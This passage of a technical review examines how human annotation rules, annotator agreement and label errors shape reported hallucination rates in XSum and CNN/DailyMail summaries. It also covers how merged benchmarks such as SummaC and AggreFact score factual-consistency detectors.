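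Goyal and Durrett acknowledge that there is no standard rule on whether inferences and world knowledge count as factual. They considered this a minor problem, reasoning that summarisers rarely produce such difficult cases. But 441 of the 917 hallucinated entities in XEnt were true, which suggests that such cases are not rare, at least for BART on XSum.

### How much of BART's error is intrinsic?

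The kinds of error found in BART's summaries also differ between schemes. In Goyal and Durrett's own annotation, 40% of the errors were intrinsic, compared with 55 of the 917 hallucinated entities (6%) in XEnt. Excluding additions that were true raises the XEnt figure to 12%. After converting the datasets to the same categories, Tang and colleagues also found that BART had proportionally more intrinsic errors in Goyal and Durrett's data and proportionally more extrinsic noun-phrase errors in CLIFF.

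Goyal and Durrett's 40% is based on few errors. If there were about 50, the 95% interval would be roughly 26% to 54%, still well above XEnt's 12%. The annotation unit probably explains much of the difference. Suppose an article says that a regulator sued a company, and the summary says that the company sued the regulator. Goyal and Durrett would mark an intrinsic event error. If the company and the regulator are named, an XEnt annotator has to label each name separately, and both names are in the article. XEnt's rules do allow an intrinsic label for an entity in the wrong context, but an annotator who checks one name at a time can easily miss an error in the relation between the two.

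CLIFF's annotators labelled individual words, so they could have marked such an error. The contrast with Goyal and Durrett must come from something else, such as different articles, different judgements about the boundary between the error types, or the conversion to common categories. Developers could conclude from Goyal and Durrett's figures that better handling of long articles would remove many of BART's errors, but from CLIFF's that they should concentrate on unsupported additions.

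### Rates that change when people quote them

Some differences arise after annotation, when one rate is mistaken for another. Cao and colleagues took XSumFaith's extrinsic rate for BertS2S (64.1%) as its overall rate. Comparing that figure with FRANK's 83.7% gives a gap of almost 20 points, nearly twice the gap between the two overall rates. The extrinsic rate is also easy to confuse with the share of BertS2S's summaries in XSumFaith that are neither faithful nor judged true, which is 65.3%.

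Laban and colleagues cite FRANK when they say that even pre-trained models can produce inconsistent summaries more than 70% of the time. This is true, but 70% is much closer to XSumFaith's error rate for BertS2S than to FRANK's.

FRANK's overall error rate of 60% combines a rate of 43% on CNN/DailyMail with one of 92% on XSum, so it depends on how many summaries come from each corpus and does not describe either one. The paper also gives conflicting error rates for two CNN/DailyMail systems. The main text gives 27% for BART and 23% for BERTSum, while the appendix gives 23.8% for BART and 27.2% for BERTSum. The systems were probably swapped in one of the two places, so FRANK is not a reliable source for which of them makes fewer errors.

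## How far do annotators agree, and how many labels are wrong?

Differences in annotation rules explain part of the variation in error rates, but annotators who follow the same rules also disagree, and sometimes they agree on a wrong label. Agreement statistics measure only the disagreement. Finding wrong labels requires rechecking the same summaries, which researchers have done for only a few of the datasets.

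### What Fleiss' kappa measures

Fleiss' kappa compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the raw agreement, the share of pairs of annotators who give an item the same label, averaged over all items. If n annotators label item i and nᵢⱼ of them choose label j, the share for that item is

Aᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With three annotators, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. C is the agreement expected by chance, Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all votes that went to label j. Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance.

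Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. The table compares a set with 50% "wrong" votes to one with 92%, FRANK's error rate on XSum.

| | Half wrong | 92% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| If one annotator votes "faithful", chance that a second agrees | 90% | 38% |

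The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. When nearly every summary is wrong, annotators can agree 90% of the time and still rarely agree on which summaries are faithful. This disagreement has little effect on the overall error rate, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs a set of reliably faithful summaries.

### Agreement in each dataset

The published figures measure agreement on different decisions about different units. QAGS and DeFacto use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement in nearly the same way as Fleiss' kappa.

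| Dataset | What annotators decided | Unit | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEnt | Which of four labels applies | Named entity | Kappa | 0.81 |
| XSumFaith | Faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | Word | Kappa | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| FRANK (both corpora) | Error or no error | Sentence | Kappa | 0.58 |
| FRANK (both corpora) | Which error category | Sentence that all three workers called wrong | Kappa | 0.39 |
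| DeFacto | Any error or none | Summary | Alpha | 0.53 |
| DeFacto | Extrinsic error or none | Summary | Alpha | 0.56 |
| DeFacto | Intrinsic error or none | Summary | Alpha | 0.19 |
| CLIFF (XSum part) | Correct, intrinsic, extrinsic or world knowledge | Word | Kappa | 0.35 |
| QAGS-XSum | Consistent or not | Sentence | Alpha | 0.34 |

Tang and colleagues list no kappa for Goyal and Durrett's annotations.

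XEnt's annotators had the highest agreement, even though they had to search the web as well as read the article. One likely reason is that they labeled names and numbers already picked out for them, so they didn't have to decide where an error began or ended. CLIFF's two annotators made a similar four-way choice, also with an outside source, but they could mark any word, and their kappa is less than half of XEnt's.

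XSumFaith's annotators could also mark any word, and Maynez and colleagues report a kappa between 0.67 (TransS2S and BertS2S) and 0.73 (TConvS2S). The contrast with CLIFF may come partly from the summarisation systems. Older systems often get half a sentence wrong, and three annotators can easily highlight much the same half. An annotator who marks an eight-word phrase also adds eight words of agreement or disagreement in one decision, so the kappa is based on fewer judgements than the number of words suggests.

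The same study found even closer agreement on whether hallucinated summaries were true, with a kappa of 0.88 for BertS2S and 0.91 for the other three systems. Annotators judged very few of these summaries true, so they would have agreed close to 90% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.91 therefore implies that about 99% of pairs of judgments agreed.

If the class balance is known, the approximate raw agreement can be calculated from κ as A = C + κ(1 − C). The figures below assume that individual votes had the same balance as the final labels. This assumption isn't necessary for FRANK, because Pagnoni and colleagues report that 91% of workers agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was wrong, and the raw agreement can be calculated from that.

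| Dataset and decision | Kappa or alpha | Chance agreement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| XEnt, four labels | 0.81 | 50% | 91% |
| FRANK, error or not | 0.58 | 57% | 82% |
| DeFacto, any error | 0.53 | 59% | 81% |
| DeFacto, extrinsic error | 0.56 | 52% | 78% |
| DeFacto, intrinsic error | 0.19 | 66% | 72% |
| QAGS-XSum, consistent or not | 0.34 | 50% | 67% |

With three annotators and a yes/no question, a raw agreement of 67% means that about half of the 239 QAGS summaries, roughly 120, had a two-to-one vote. A single changed vote could have reversed any of these labels. The overall error rate of 51.5% is more stable than the individual labels because some reversals would cancel out.

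FRANK reports a kappa of 0.58 across all 4,942 sentences, about four fifths of them from CNN/DailyMail, and gives no separate figure for XSum. If 92% of the votes on XSum were "wrong", chance agreement there would be 85%, which is higher than the raw agreement on the whole dataset. Workers would therefore have to agree more often on XSum than they did overall to reach a kappa above zero.

The agreement figure of 0.39 for error categories excludes every sentence on which workers disagreed about whether there was an error. It therefore measures agreement on how to classify the clearest errors, and the doubtful ones are probably harder to classify. Pagnoni and colleagues call this agreement "moderate", while Wang and colleagues call their 0.34 on XSum "fair". These labels don't help much in comparing datasets because they don't reflect the unit of annotation, the number of categories or the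 class balance.

DeFacto's annotators also wrote explanations, instructions and corrected summaries, and Liu and colleagues measured how much these overlapped in wording. Different annotators' corrections of the same summary scored 71.8 out of 100, their instructions 51.0 and their explanations 30.5. Two corrections would overlap heavily even if the annotators had fixed different errors, because they changed so little that a corrected summary scored 75.8 on average against the original. When asked for one sentence from the article as evidence, annotators chose matching sentences 44% of the time.

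### Why other papers list 0.80 and 0.53

Later papers sometimes give a kappa of 0.80 for XSumFaith and 0.53 for FRANK. Both figures come from Laban and colleagues, who calculated Fleiss' kappa themselves when they converted the datasets to yes-or-no labels for the SummaC benchmark. They do not specify the unit of comparison, but it was probably the whole summary. Merging intrinsic and extrinsic errors removes disagreements about the type of error, and ignoring where the errors were marked removes disagreements about which words are wrong. This would explain why XSumFaith's figure is higher than the one originally reported. FRANK's figure is slightly lower than the original, possibly because its CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences, and workers who disagree about one sentence may then disagree about the whole summary.

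Tang and colleagues repeat both numbers in an overview of datasets. The adjacent column gives the original annotation unit as the span for XSumFaith and the sentence for FRANK, so a reader would naturally take 0.80 as agreement about spans. The column of kappas also includes the QAGS figures of 0.34 and 0.51, which are alphas.

If the kappa of 0.80 does describe verdicts on whole summaries, it helps to explain XSumFaith's original error rate. About 10% of the summaries are consistent in SummaC's version, and with so few consistent summaries, a kappa of 0.80 implies that the annotators disagreed on only 5% or 6% of them all. All three would then have objected to some 84% of the summaries, but only about 77% count as hallucinated under the original rule. The difference would be summaries that all three considered wrong without agreeing on the same word or type of error.

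### Crowd workers and experts

Crowd workers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so some researchers compare their labels with an expert's. Pagnoni and colleagues compared the majority vote of three workers with one expert's judgement and found a Cohen's kappa (the version for two raters) of 0.86. They base their claim of nearly perfect agreement on this figure. It is not comparable with the 0.58 among individual workers, because a majority vote overrides a single worker's mistake.

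The paper describes the 201 items in the comparison as 10 summaries from each corpus, but 20 summaries would contain only about 40 sentences. The expert probably labelled all the systems' summaries of 10 articles from each corpus, which would contain about 200. In that case, only about 40 of the 201 sentences come from XSum, and the 0.86 mostly reflects CNN/DailyMail.

Other comparisons are less favourable to crowd workers. Pagnoni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.65 with experts, and more than nine reached at most 0.74. Laban and colleagues note that the FactCC team labelled its dataset of CNN/DailyMail summaries itself because crowd workers agreed too little. In SummEval, crowd and expert ratings barely correlated.

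Crowdsourcing can also fail despite careful preparation. In *Real-World Summarization*, a study outside news, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked people to mark errors in short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They ran three pilot studies, recruited 124 native English speakers with good records on the Prolific platform and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. Only 24% passed. When they checked 60 marked passages, 32 contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as unsupported when they could not quickly find it in a long description.

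Errors are harder to define in promotional texts, which are supposed to sound enthusiastic, than in news summaries. FRANK also screened its workers more strictly. But any task with a long source carries the same risk that a worker will give up searching and report an error that isn't there.

### The errors that DeFacto's workers missed

The best evidence about wrong labels on XSum comes from DeFacto, where workers mostly made the opposite mistake. To test language models, Peisakhovsky and colleagues wanted a complete list of the errors in each summary. They checked 1,650 of DeFacto's PEGASUS summaries in two stages. Of these, 1,150 had been labelled inconsistent and 500 consistent.

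In the first stage, they turned each worker's explanation into a separate description of each error. They removed summaries that were almost entirely invented, because listing individual errors in them would be pointless. In a sample of 655 errors, 25% needed no rewriting and 49% only had to be separated from others in the same explanation. The rest needed more work, often because the explanation was vague.

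Only 3% were objections to something the article supports. For example, one summary put almost half of Welsh school closures "over the past decade" in rural areas. In the article, 89 of the 157 closures between 2006–07 and 2015–16 were rural, which is more than half, so the worker was right to object to the proportion. But the worker also objected to "the past decade", which the article supports.

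In the second stage, they prompted GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, even if some were false alarms, and then judged each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%. They also found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent.

They discarded 181 summaries with suggestions that they could neither confirm nor reject. One summary had the astronaut Chris Hadfield leaving the International Space Station, but the article mentioned only that "the time came for his departure". Another called an accident "serious" when the article reported that the injured needed hospital treatment. The totals before and after this stage imply that about 88 of the discarded summaries came from the 500 labelled consistent.

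| Second check of 500 "consistent" summaries | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still consistent | 284 | 57% |
| Contains an error | 128 | 26% |
| Unclear | about 88 | about 18% |

DeFacto's original error rate of 71% is therefore probably too low. If the same share of all its "consistent" summaries contains an error, the rate rises to about 78%, or about 84% if the unclear cases also count. Both corrections are much larger than the sampling error of about 1.8 percentage points.

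The new labels also have limits. Most summaries had only one judge in the second check. Two people independently judged GPT-4o's suggestions for a sample of 150 and agreed on 88% (Cohen's kappa 0.73), but this doesn't measure errors that GPT-4o also missed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on the finished benchmark and examined 150 of the errors it failed to find. Of these, 102 were true statements that the article did not contain. When they replaced such statements with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false versions. GPT-4o tends to accept an unsupported statement that matches what it learned in training, so true additions are probably common among the errors still missing from the benchmark.

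### Mislabelled or ambiguous?

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate wrong labels, which can be corrected, from ambiguous cases, where the label depends on how an error is defined. They used data from 14 benchmarks in which the task is to judge whether a document supports a statement, including the XSum summaries that Tang and colleagues pooled.

Before looking for wrong labels, they removed about 42% of the statements because nobody could verify them on their own, such as a sentence about "this" with no indication of what "this" was. They removed another 3% that copied the document closely. They then balanced supported and unsupported statements, leaving 1,749, and searched these in three steps:

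1. Four language models judged every statement and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three model judges rated whether an explanation was complete, logically coherent and faithful. Only cases that all three approved went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors examined each case. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

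If neither person saw anything debatable, a statement counted as mislabelled when both accepted the model's reasoning and as a model error when both rejected it. Everything else counted as ambiguous. The two people initially agreed on only 52% of the cases, so the team reviewed many of the disagreements again to remove simple mistakes.

| Result | Statements | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 6.7% |
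| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not examined by people | 1,405 | 80.3% |

The first two rates are minimums, because people never saw a wrong label if all four models agreed with it. They also apply to a filtered and balanced sample, not to the original datasets. The 26% found in DeFacto is much higher partly because it covers only summaries labelled consistent, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues searched each one for any overlooked detail.

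The XSum sample began with 50 supported and 50 unsupported summaries. After the review it had 42 supported, 49 unsupported and 9 ambiguous, so nearly all the net loss was among summaries labelled supported. On CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, supported summaries rose from 47 to 62, so at least 15 of the 47 "unsupported" labels were wrong. The XSum numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in DeFacto, where "faithful" labels were less reliable than "unfaithful" ones.

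Missing or indirect information in the document caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, vague or ambiguous language 30%, outside knowledge 20% and the precision of numbers 10%. An example of missing information is a statement that gives a person's full name when the document does not. XSum summaries often add names this way. FRANK's rule counts these additions as errors, so some cases that Seo and colleagues call ambiguous would be labelled unfaithful in another dataset. Ding and colleagues' Out-Dependent category would cover many of the same cases.

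Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous statements changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, behind three general models it had previously outranked, including OpenAI's o1. On the ambiguous statements alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels best, with an F1 score of 30.9 against 9.4 for o1. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label such cases by different conventions. But the way these statements were selected also tends to lower general models' scores, because a statement could be classed as ambiguous only if a language model's answer had differed from its label, and other language models' answers are likely to differ for the same reasons.

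### Do annotators accept mostly correct summaries?

Annotators may also miss errors systematically. Under most definitions of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But in *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary often accept it if most of it is correct.

To test this without human labels for each sentence, they had five language models judge every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They then combined the judgements for each summary by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If human labels correlate at least as closely with the mean as with the minimum, that suggests people are averaging.

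With a perfect judge and strict annotators, the minimum would equal the human label and the correlation would be 1. If summaries have M sentences and each is faithful with probability p, independently of the others, the correlation with the mean would be

ρ = √(M pᴹ⁻¹ (1 − p) / (1 − pᴹ)).

This is 0.89 for three sentences and p = 0.8, and exactly 1 for one sentence, because the minimum and the mean of a single number are the same. The method therefore cannot detect averaging in one-sentence summaries, and Zhang and colleagues excluded them. Only one of the 22,224 items they tested comes from XSum.

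Judges also make mistakes, and one false alarm turns the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. If a judge makes too many errors, even strict annotators will seem to be averaging. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would happen once the judge's error rate per sentence reached 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, but at no rate below 50% on the other two benchmarks. They estimated the judges' real error rates by labelling 25 summaries from each benchmark. On AggreFact-CNN the estimates were 12% to 16%, below the 17.5% limit. They write that the confidence intervals are also below the limit, but the upper ends in their appendix for that benchmark are between 22% and 26%, which is above it.

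| Benchmark | Items | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" items in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that a person confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

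The mean fitted the labels better than the minimum for every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but both results are weak evidence about how people judge summaries. HaluEval has no human judgements. Its makers treated CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and other generated text, which the sentence-splitting program often broke into fragments. In the sample checked by hand, 54% of the resulting sentences were unusable, and only 4% of the items contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences, which are the only items on which the minimum and the mean differ. For two of the judges, the maximum, which accepts a text if any one sentence is correct, fitted the labels better than the mean, although no annotator is likely to follow that rule.

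AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm contain human judgements of summaries, but the differences there are mostly small and vary by judge. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that such small differences could occur even if 40% to 60% of the labels came from averaging, so the results do not rule out averaging either. AggreFact-CNN is also poorly suited to testing for averaging, because 618 of its 1,017 summaries come from FRANK, CLIFF and PolyTope, whose annotators marked sentences or spans and never judged the summary as a whole.

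The manual check gives more direct evidence that some "faithful" labels are wrong. One summary said Barcelona was six points clear, but the article said the team was six games from the title. Other confirmed errors are leftover web text that an annotator could reasonably have ignored, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news.

The part of the study most relevant to XSum is an additional test within sentences. A sentence can make several claims, and an annotator might accept it because most of them are correct. Zhang and colleagues used TofuEval, which contains summaries of dialogue, and MSumBench, both of which have human labels for individual sentences. A language model split each sentence into about five claims on average, and the same five judges checked every claim. The mean of a sentence's claim scores fitted the human labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons,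 by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench.

However, false alarms are a bigger problem here. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct claims, it will flag 41% of faithful sentences that contain five claims. Even when all five judges rejected a claim in a sentence labelled faithful, a person confirmed the error in only 4 of 10 cases from TofuEval and 5 of 10 from MSumBench. One of the confirmed sentences cites Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386 and is otherwise correct.

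An XSum summary often puts a name, a place, a number and an event into one sentence. A similar tendency would therefore lower error rates more in QAGS, where workers judged whole sentences, than in XEnt, where annotators checked each name. The errors that DeFacto's workers missed are consistent with this. But a worker who notices a wrong detail and accepts it anyway gives the same label as one who never notices it, so the labels in either study can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Better instructions might help workers who accept errors they notice, but workers who don't notice them would need a task that requires checking each claim.

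## What happens when the datasets are merged into one benchmark?

A detector tested on a single dataset may do well only because it suits that dataset's summarisers or labelling rules. Researchers have therefore merged the datasets into larger benchmarks. Laban and colleagues combined six for SummaC, and Liyan Tang and colleagues combined nine for AggreFact. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, then included part of AggreFact in LLM-AggreFact, which also covers answers to questions and other text from language models. All three benchmarks give each summary one label, consistent or inconsistent.

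### From spans, categories and ratings to one label

The original annotators worked in different formats, so each dataset needs its own conversion rule.

| Dataset | Original annotation | When a summary counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith | Intrinsic and extrinsic spans | No hallucination of either type, probably by majority vote |
| FRANK | Error categories for each sentence | Most annotators found no error |
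| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Every annotator gave a 5 for consistency |
| PolyTope | Eight types of error | SummaC: none of five accuracy errors. AggreFact: the same, but additions, omissions and duplications are allowed |
| FactCC | Consistent or inconsistent | Label unchanged |

Conversion discards the position, type and number of the errors, along with any disagreement between annotators. In SummEval, a summary with ratings of 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one with three ratings of 1.

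Converting labels can also change what they mean. A PolyTope summary that only leaves something out is labeled inconsistent in SummaC. Tang and colleagues changed this rule because an omission is not a factual error. The difference in SummEval's labels is harder to explain. SummaC labels 90.6% of 1,700 SummEval summaries consistent, while the TRUE benchmark labels 81.6% of 1,600 consistent under what should be the same rule. Even if the 100 additional summaries were all consistent, TRUE's share would rise only to about 83%, so the two benchmarks must have applied the rule differently.

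The benchmarks include different XSum datasets:

| XSum-based dataset | SummaC | AggreFact | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith | 2,500 summaries, including references | 1,853 machine summaries | No |
| FRANK (XSum part) | Yes | No, same summaries as XSumFaith | No |
| QAGS-XSum | No | 239 | Yes |
| XEnt | No | 696 | Yes |
| CLIFF (XSum part) | No | 300 | Yes |
| Goyal and Durrett | No | 100 | Yes |
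| DeFacto | No | No | No |

LLM-AggreFact takes only the summaries by BART, PEGASUS and similar models from AggreFact, so XSumFaith and FRANK's XSum summaries drop out.

Merging can put contradictory rules under one label. Where XSumFaith and FRANK disagreed about the same summary, Tang and colleagues chose a label themselves. They do not explain how they converted XEnt, which has a separate category for true additions, but the totals give some indication. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 285 supported and 273 unsupported summaries in LLM-AggreFact's XSum test set. Judging by the published error rates, QAGS can contribute about 58 of the supported summaries and CLIFF at most 73, and Goyal and Durrett's data contributes only 50 summaries in total. At least 104 of the 239 XEnt summaries (44%) must therefore be labelled supported.

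By the earlier estimates, about 25% of XEnt's summaries have no hallucinated entities, and about 52% have either none or only true ones. AggreFact therefore probably counts XEnt's true additions as correct, although clustering of errors makes this less certain. XSumFaith counts true additions as errors, so no detector that treats them consistently can match all of AggreFact's XSum labels.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

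The share of consistent summaries in SummaC's datasets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. With such uneven data, a detector can be right most of the time by always giving the same answer. Laban and colleagues therefore chose balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful summaries accepted / all faithful summaries + unfaithful summaries rejected / all unfaithful summaries)

Suppose a test set has 100 faithful and 900 unfaithful summaries, close to the proportions in SummaC's version of XSumFaith. Detector A labels every summary unfaithful, while Detector B labels 80% of each kind correctly.

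| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries accepted | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unfaithful summaries rejected | 900 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |

Plain accuracy favours A, which is useless for finding faithful summaries. Balanced accuracy gives A the same score as guessing.

Detector B has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but it accepts 80 faithful summaries and 180 unfaithful ones, so only 31% of the summaries it accepts are faithful. With equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, that share would be 80%. Anyone using a detector to filter XSum summaries therefore needs to know both the detector's accuracy and the summariser's error rate.

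On SummaC's version of XSumFaith, the best of eight detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. The same detector scored 89.5% on FactCC, which contains CNN/DailyMail summaries. A simple program that flags names in the summary missing from the article came second on XSumFaith with 63.3%, ahead of several far more elaborate methods, probably because so many XSum errors are added names.

### AggreFact's test of nine detectors

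Tang and colleagues suspected that detectors had improved mainly at catching the obvious errors of outdated summarisers. They divided the summaries into three groups by the age of the system:

- **Older systems** came before summarisers adopted Transformers, and include PtGen and TConvS2S.
- **Early Transformers** include BERTSum, TransS2S and BertS2S.
- **Recent systems** are BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were the best fine-tuned models at the time.

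They tested nine detectors. DAE, from Goyal and Durrett, judges each grammatical link between two words. QuestEval and QAFactEval compare answers to questions, as QAGS does. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, which share the SummaC benchmark's name, use an entailment model to estimate whether one sentence follows from another. SummaC-ZS scores each summary sentence against the article sentence that best supports it, then averages the scores. In an example from Laban and colleagues, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. SummaC-Conv also uses the scores of the other article sentences.

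The remaining four detectors are prompts for ChatGPT. ChatGPT-ZS is a prompt for a yes or no answer, ChatGPT-CoT for reasoning before the answer, ChatGPT-DA for a score from 0 to 100, and ChatGPT-Star for a rating of one to five stars.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. DAE has no scores for the two earlier XSum groups because those summaries come from XSumFaith, which Goyal and Durrett used to train it.

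| Detector | CNN/DailyMail: older | CNN/DailyMail: early Transformers | CNN/DailyMail: recent | XSum: older | XSum: early Transformers | XSum: recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
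| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT-CoT | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT-DA | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-Star | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every detector did worse on summaries from recent systems than on those from older ones. Tang and colleagues report an average drop of about 10 points, which matches the average for the five detectors that do not use ChatGPT. The average drop across all nine detectors is about 13 points. Older systems produced 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a single score for the whole set would mostly reflect performance on outdated errors.

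The age groups also contain different mixtures of datasets, which could account for some of the fall. FRANK helps check this because the same workers judged summaries from its older systems and from BART under the same rules. On its CNN/DailyMail summaries, the eight detectors other than ChatGPT-CoT still lost an average of about 13 points. In SummEval, most detectors also did worse on recent systems, although SummaC-Conv and ChatGPT-ZS improved slightly.

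On XSum, detector performance does not decline steadily as the summarization systems get newer. Most of the detectors that do not use ChatGPT did slightly better on recent systems than on older ones, and the ChatGPT prompts did best on early Transformers. All the summaries from older systems and early Transformers come from XSumFaith and none of the recent ones do, so comparing recent systems with earlier ones also means comparing different annotators and annotation rules.

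ChatGPT-CoT's results show why counting the errors a detector catches is not enough. It rejected between 77% and 94% of XSum summaries with a single type of error, depending on the type. Yet its balanced accuracy on the older systems' summaries was 50.1%, so it must have rejected faithful summaries about as often as unfaithful ones.

Detectors' scores also vary between the XSum datasets. On summaries from recent systems, DAE ranged from 64.4% on Goyal and Durrett's data to 75.6% on QAGS, while QuestEval scored 81.4% on Goyal and Durrett's data and 56.0% on QAGS. Some of this variation is chance, because Goyal and Durrett's test set has only 50 summaries. The published breakdown also gives six of the nine detectors the same score on XEnt as on CLIFF, which is almost certainly a copying error.

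### One threshold or several

Most detectors give a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a summary counts as consistent. For the results above, Tang and colleagues used validation data to set a separate threshold for each detector, dataset and age group. For every detector, the average threshold was lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

XSum summaries reword the article more heavily, so even faithful ones get low scores. SummaC-ZS has particular difficulty with them because an XSum sentence often combines facts from several article sentences, and no single one fully supports it.

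Suppose a detector typically gives faithful summaries 0.9 and unfaithful ones 0.6 on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.4 and 0.2 on XSum. No single threshold then separates faithful from unfaithful summaries on both datasets. A threshold of 0.75 works on CNN/DailyMail but rejects the faithful XSum summaries, and a threshold of 0.3 works on XSum but accepts the unfaithful CNN/DailyMail summaries.

Separate thresholds require labelled examples from each dataset, which someone checking new summaries usually lacks. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on summaries from recent systems using one threshold per detector. DAE led on XSum with 70.2%, followed by SummaC-Conv with 65.0%. QuestEval led on CNN/DailyMail, also with 70.2%, but its lead over the other detectors that do not use ChatGPT was not statistically significant. SummaC-Conv, which had led on CNN/DailyMail with separate thresholds,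 fell there from 70.3% to 61.0%.

Thresholds don't explain all of the change between the two tests. ChatGPT-ZS outputs yes or no and needs no threshold, but its CNN/DailyMail score fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. The first figure is an average of scores on separate datasets, while the second appears to be calculated on all the summaries pooled together. The average includes some odd results, such as those for the 34 recent PolyTope summaries. The published scores there are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that all 34 summaries have the same label. Balanced accuracy is not meaningful for such a set, yet ChatGPT-ZS's 94.1% raised its average.

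For LLM-AggreFact, Tang, Laban and Durrett set the threshold at the midpoint of each detector's scale, usually 0.5, so that the results would show how a detector performs without tuning. They also report results with a threshold tuned for each dataset. Four detectors have scores on the recent XSum summaries in both papers:

| Detector | Tang and colleagues: several thresholds | Tang and colleagues: one threshold | *MiniCheck*: tuned for XSum | *MiniCheck*: midpoint |
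|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 73.1 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 67.0 | 65.0 | 69.7 | 54.5 |
| QAFactEval | 65.9 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 56.1 | 56.4 | 67.2 | 61.5 |

DAE's score falls by 14 points from the first column to the last. SummaC-Conv scores 15 points lower with the midpoint threshold than with the tuned one, which takes it from competitive to barely better than guessing. SummaC-ZS scored higher with an untuned midpoint threshold than with Tang and colleagues' tuned thresholds, so the software or its settings must also have differed between the papers.

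The MiniCheck detectors depend much less on threshold tuning. The largest of the three, trained partly on examples that GPT-4 generated, scored 74.3% on XSum with the threshold at the midpoint and 74.8% with a tuned threshold.

### Telling corpora apart instead of finding errors

Merging CNN/DailyMail and XSum creates another problem. XSum summaries contain errors far more often, so a detector can score well by telling the two corpora apart, without checking any facts. In FRANK, 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries contain an error. At these rates, a program that accepted all of 1,250 CNN/DailyMail summaries and rejected all of 1,000 XSum summaries would accept about 90% of the faithful summaries and reject 63% of the unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 76.5%.

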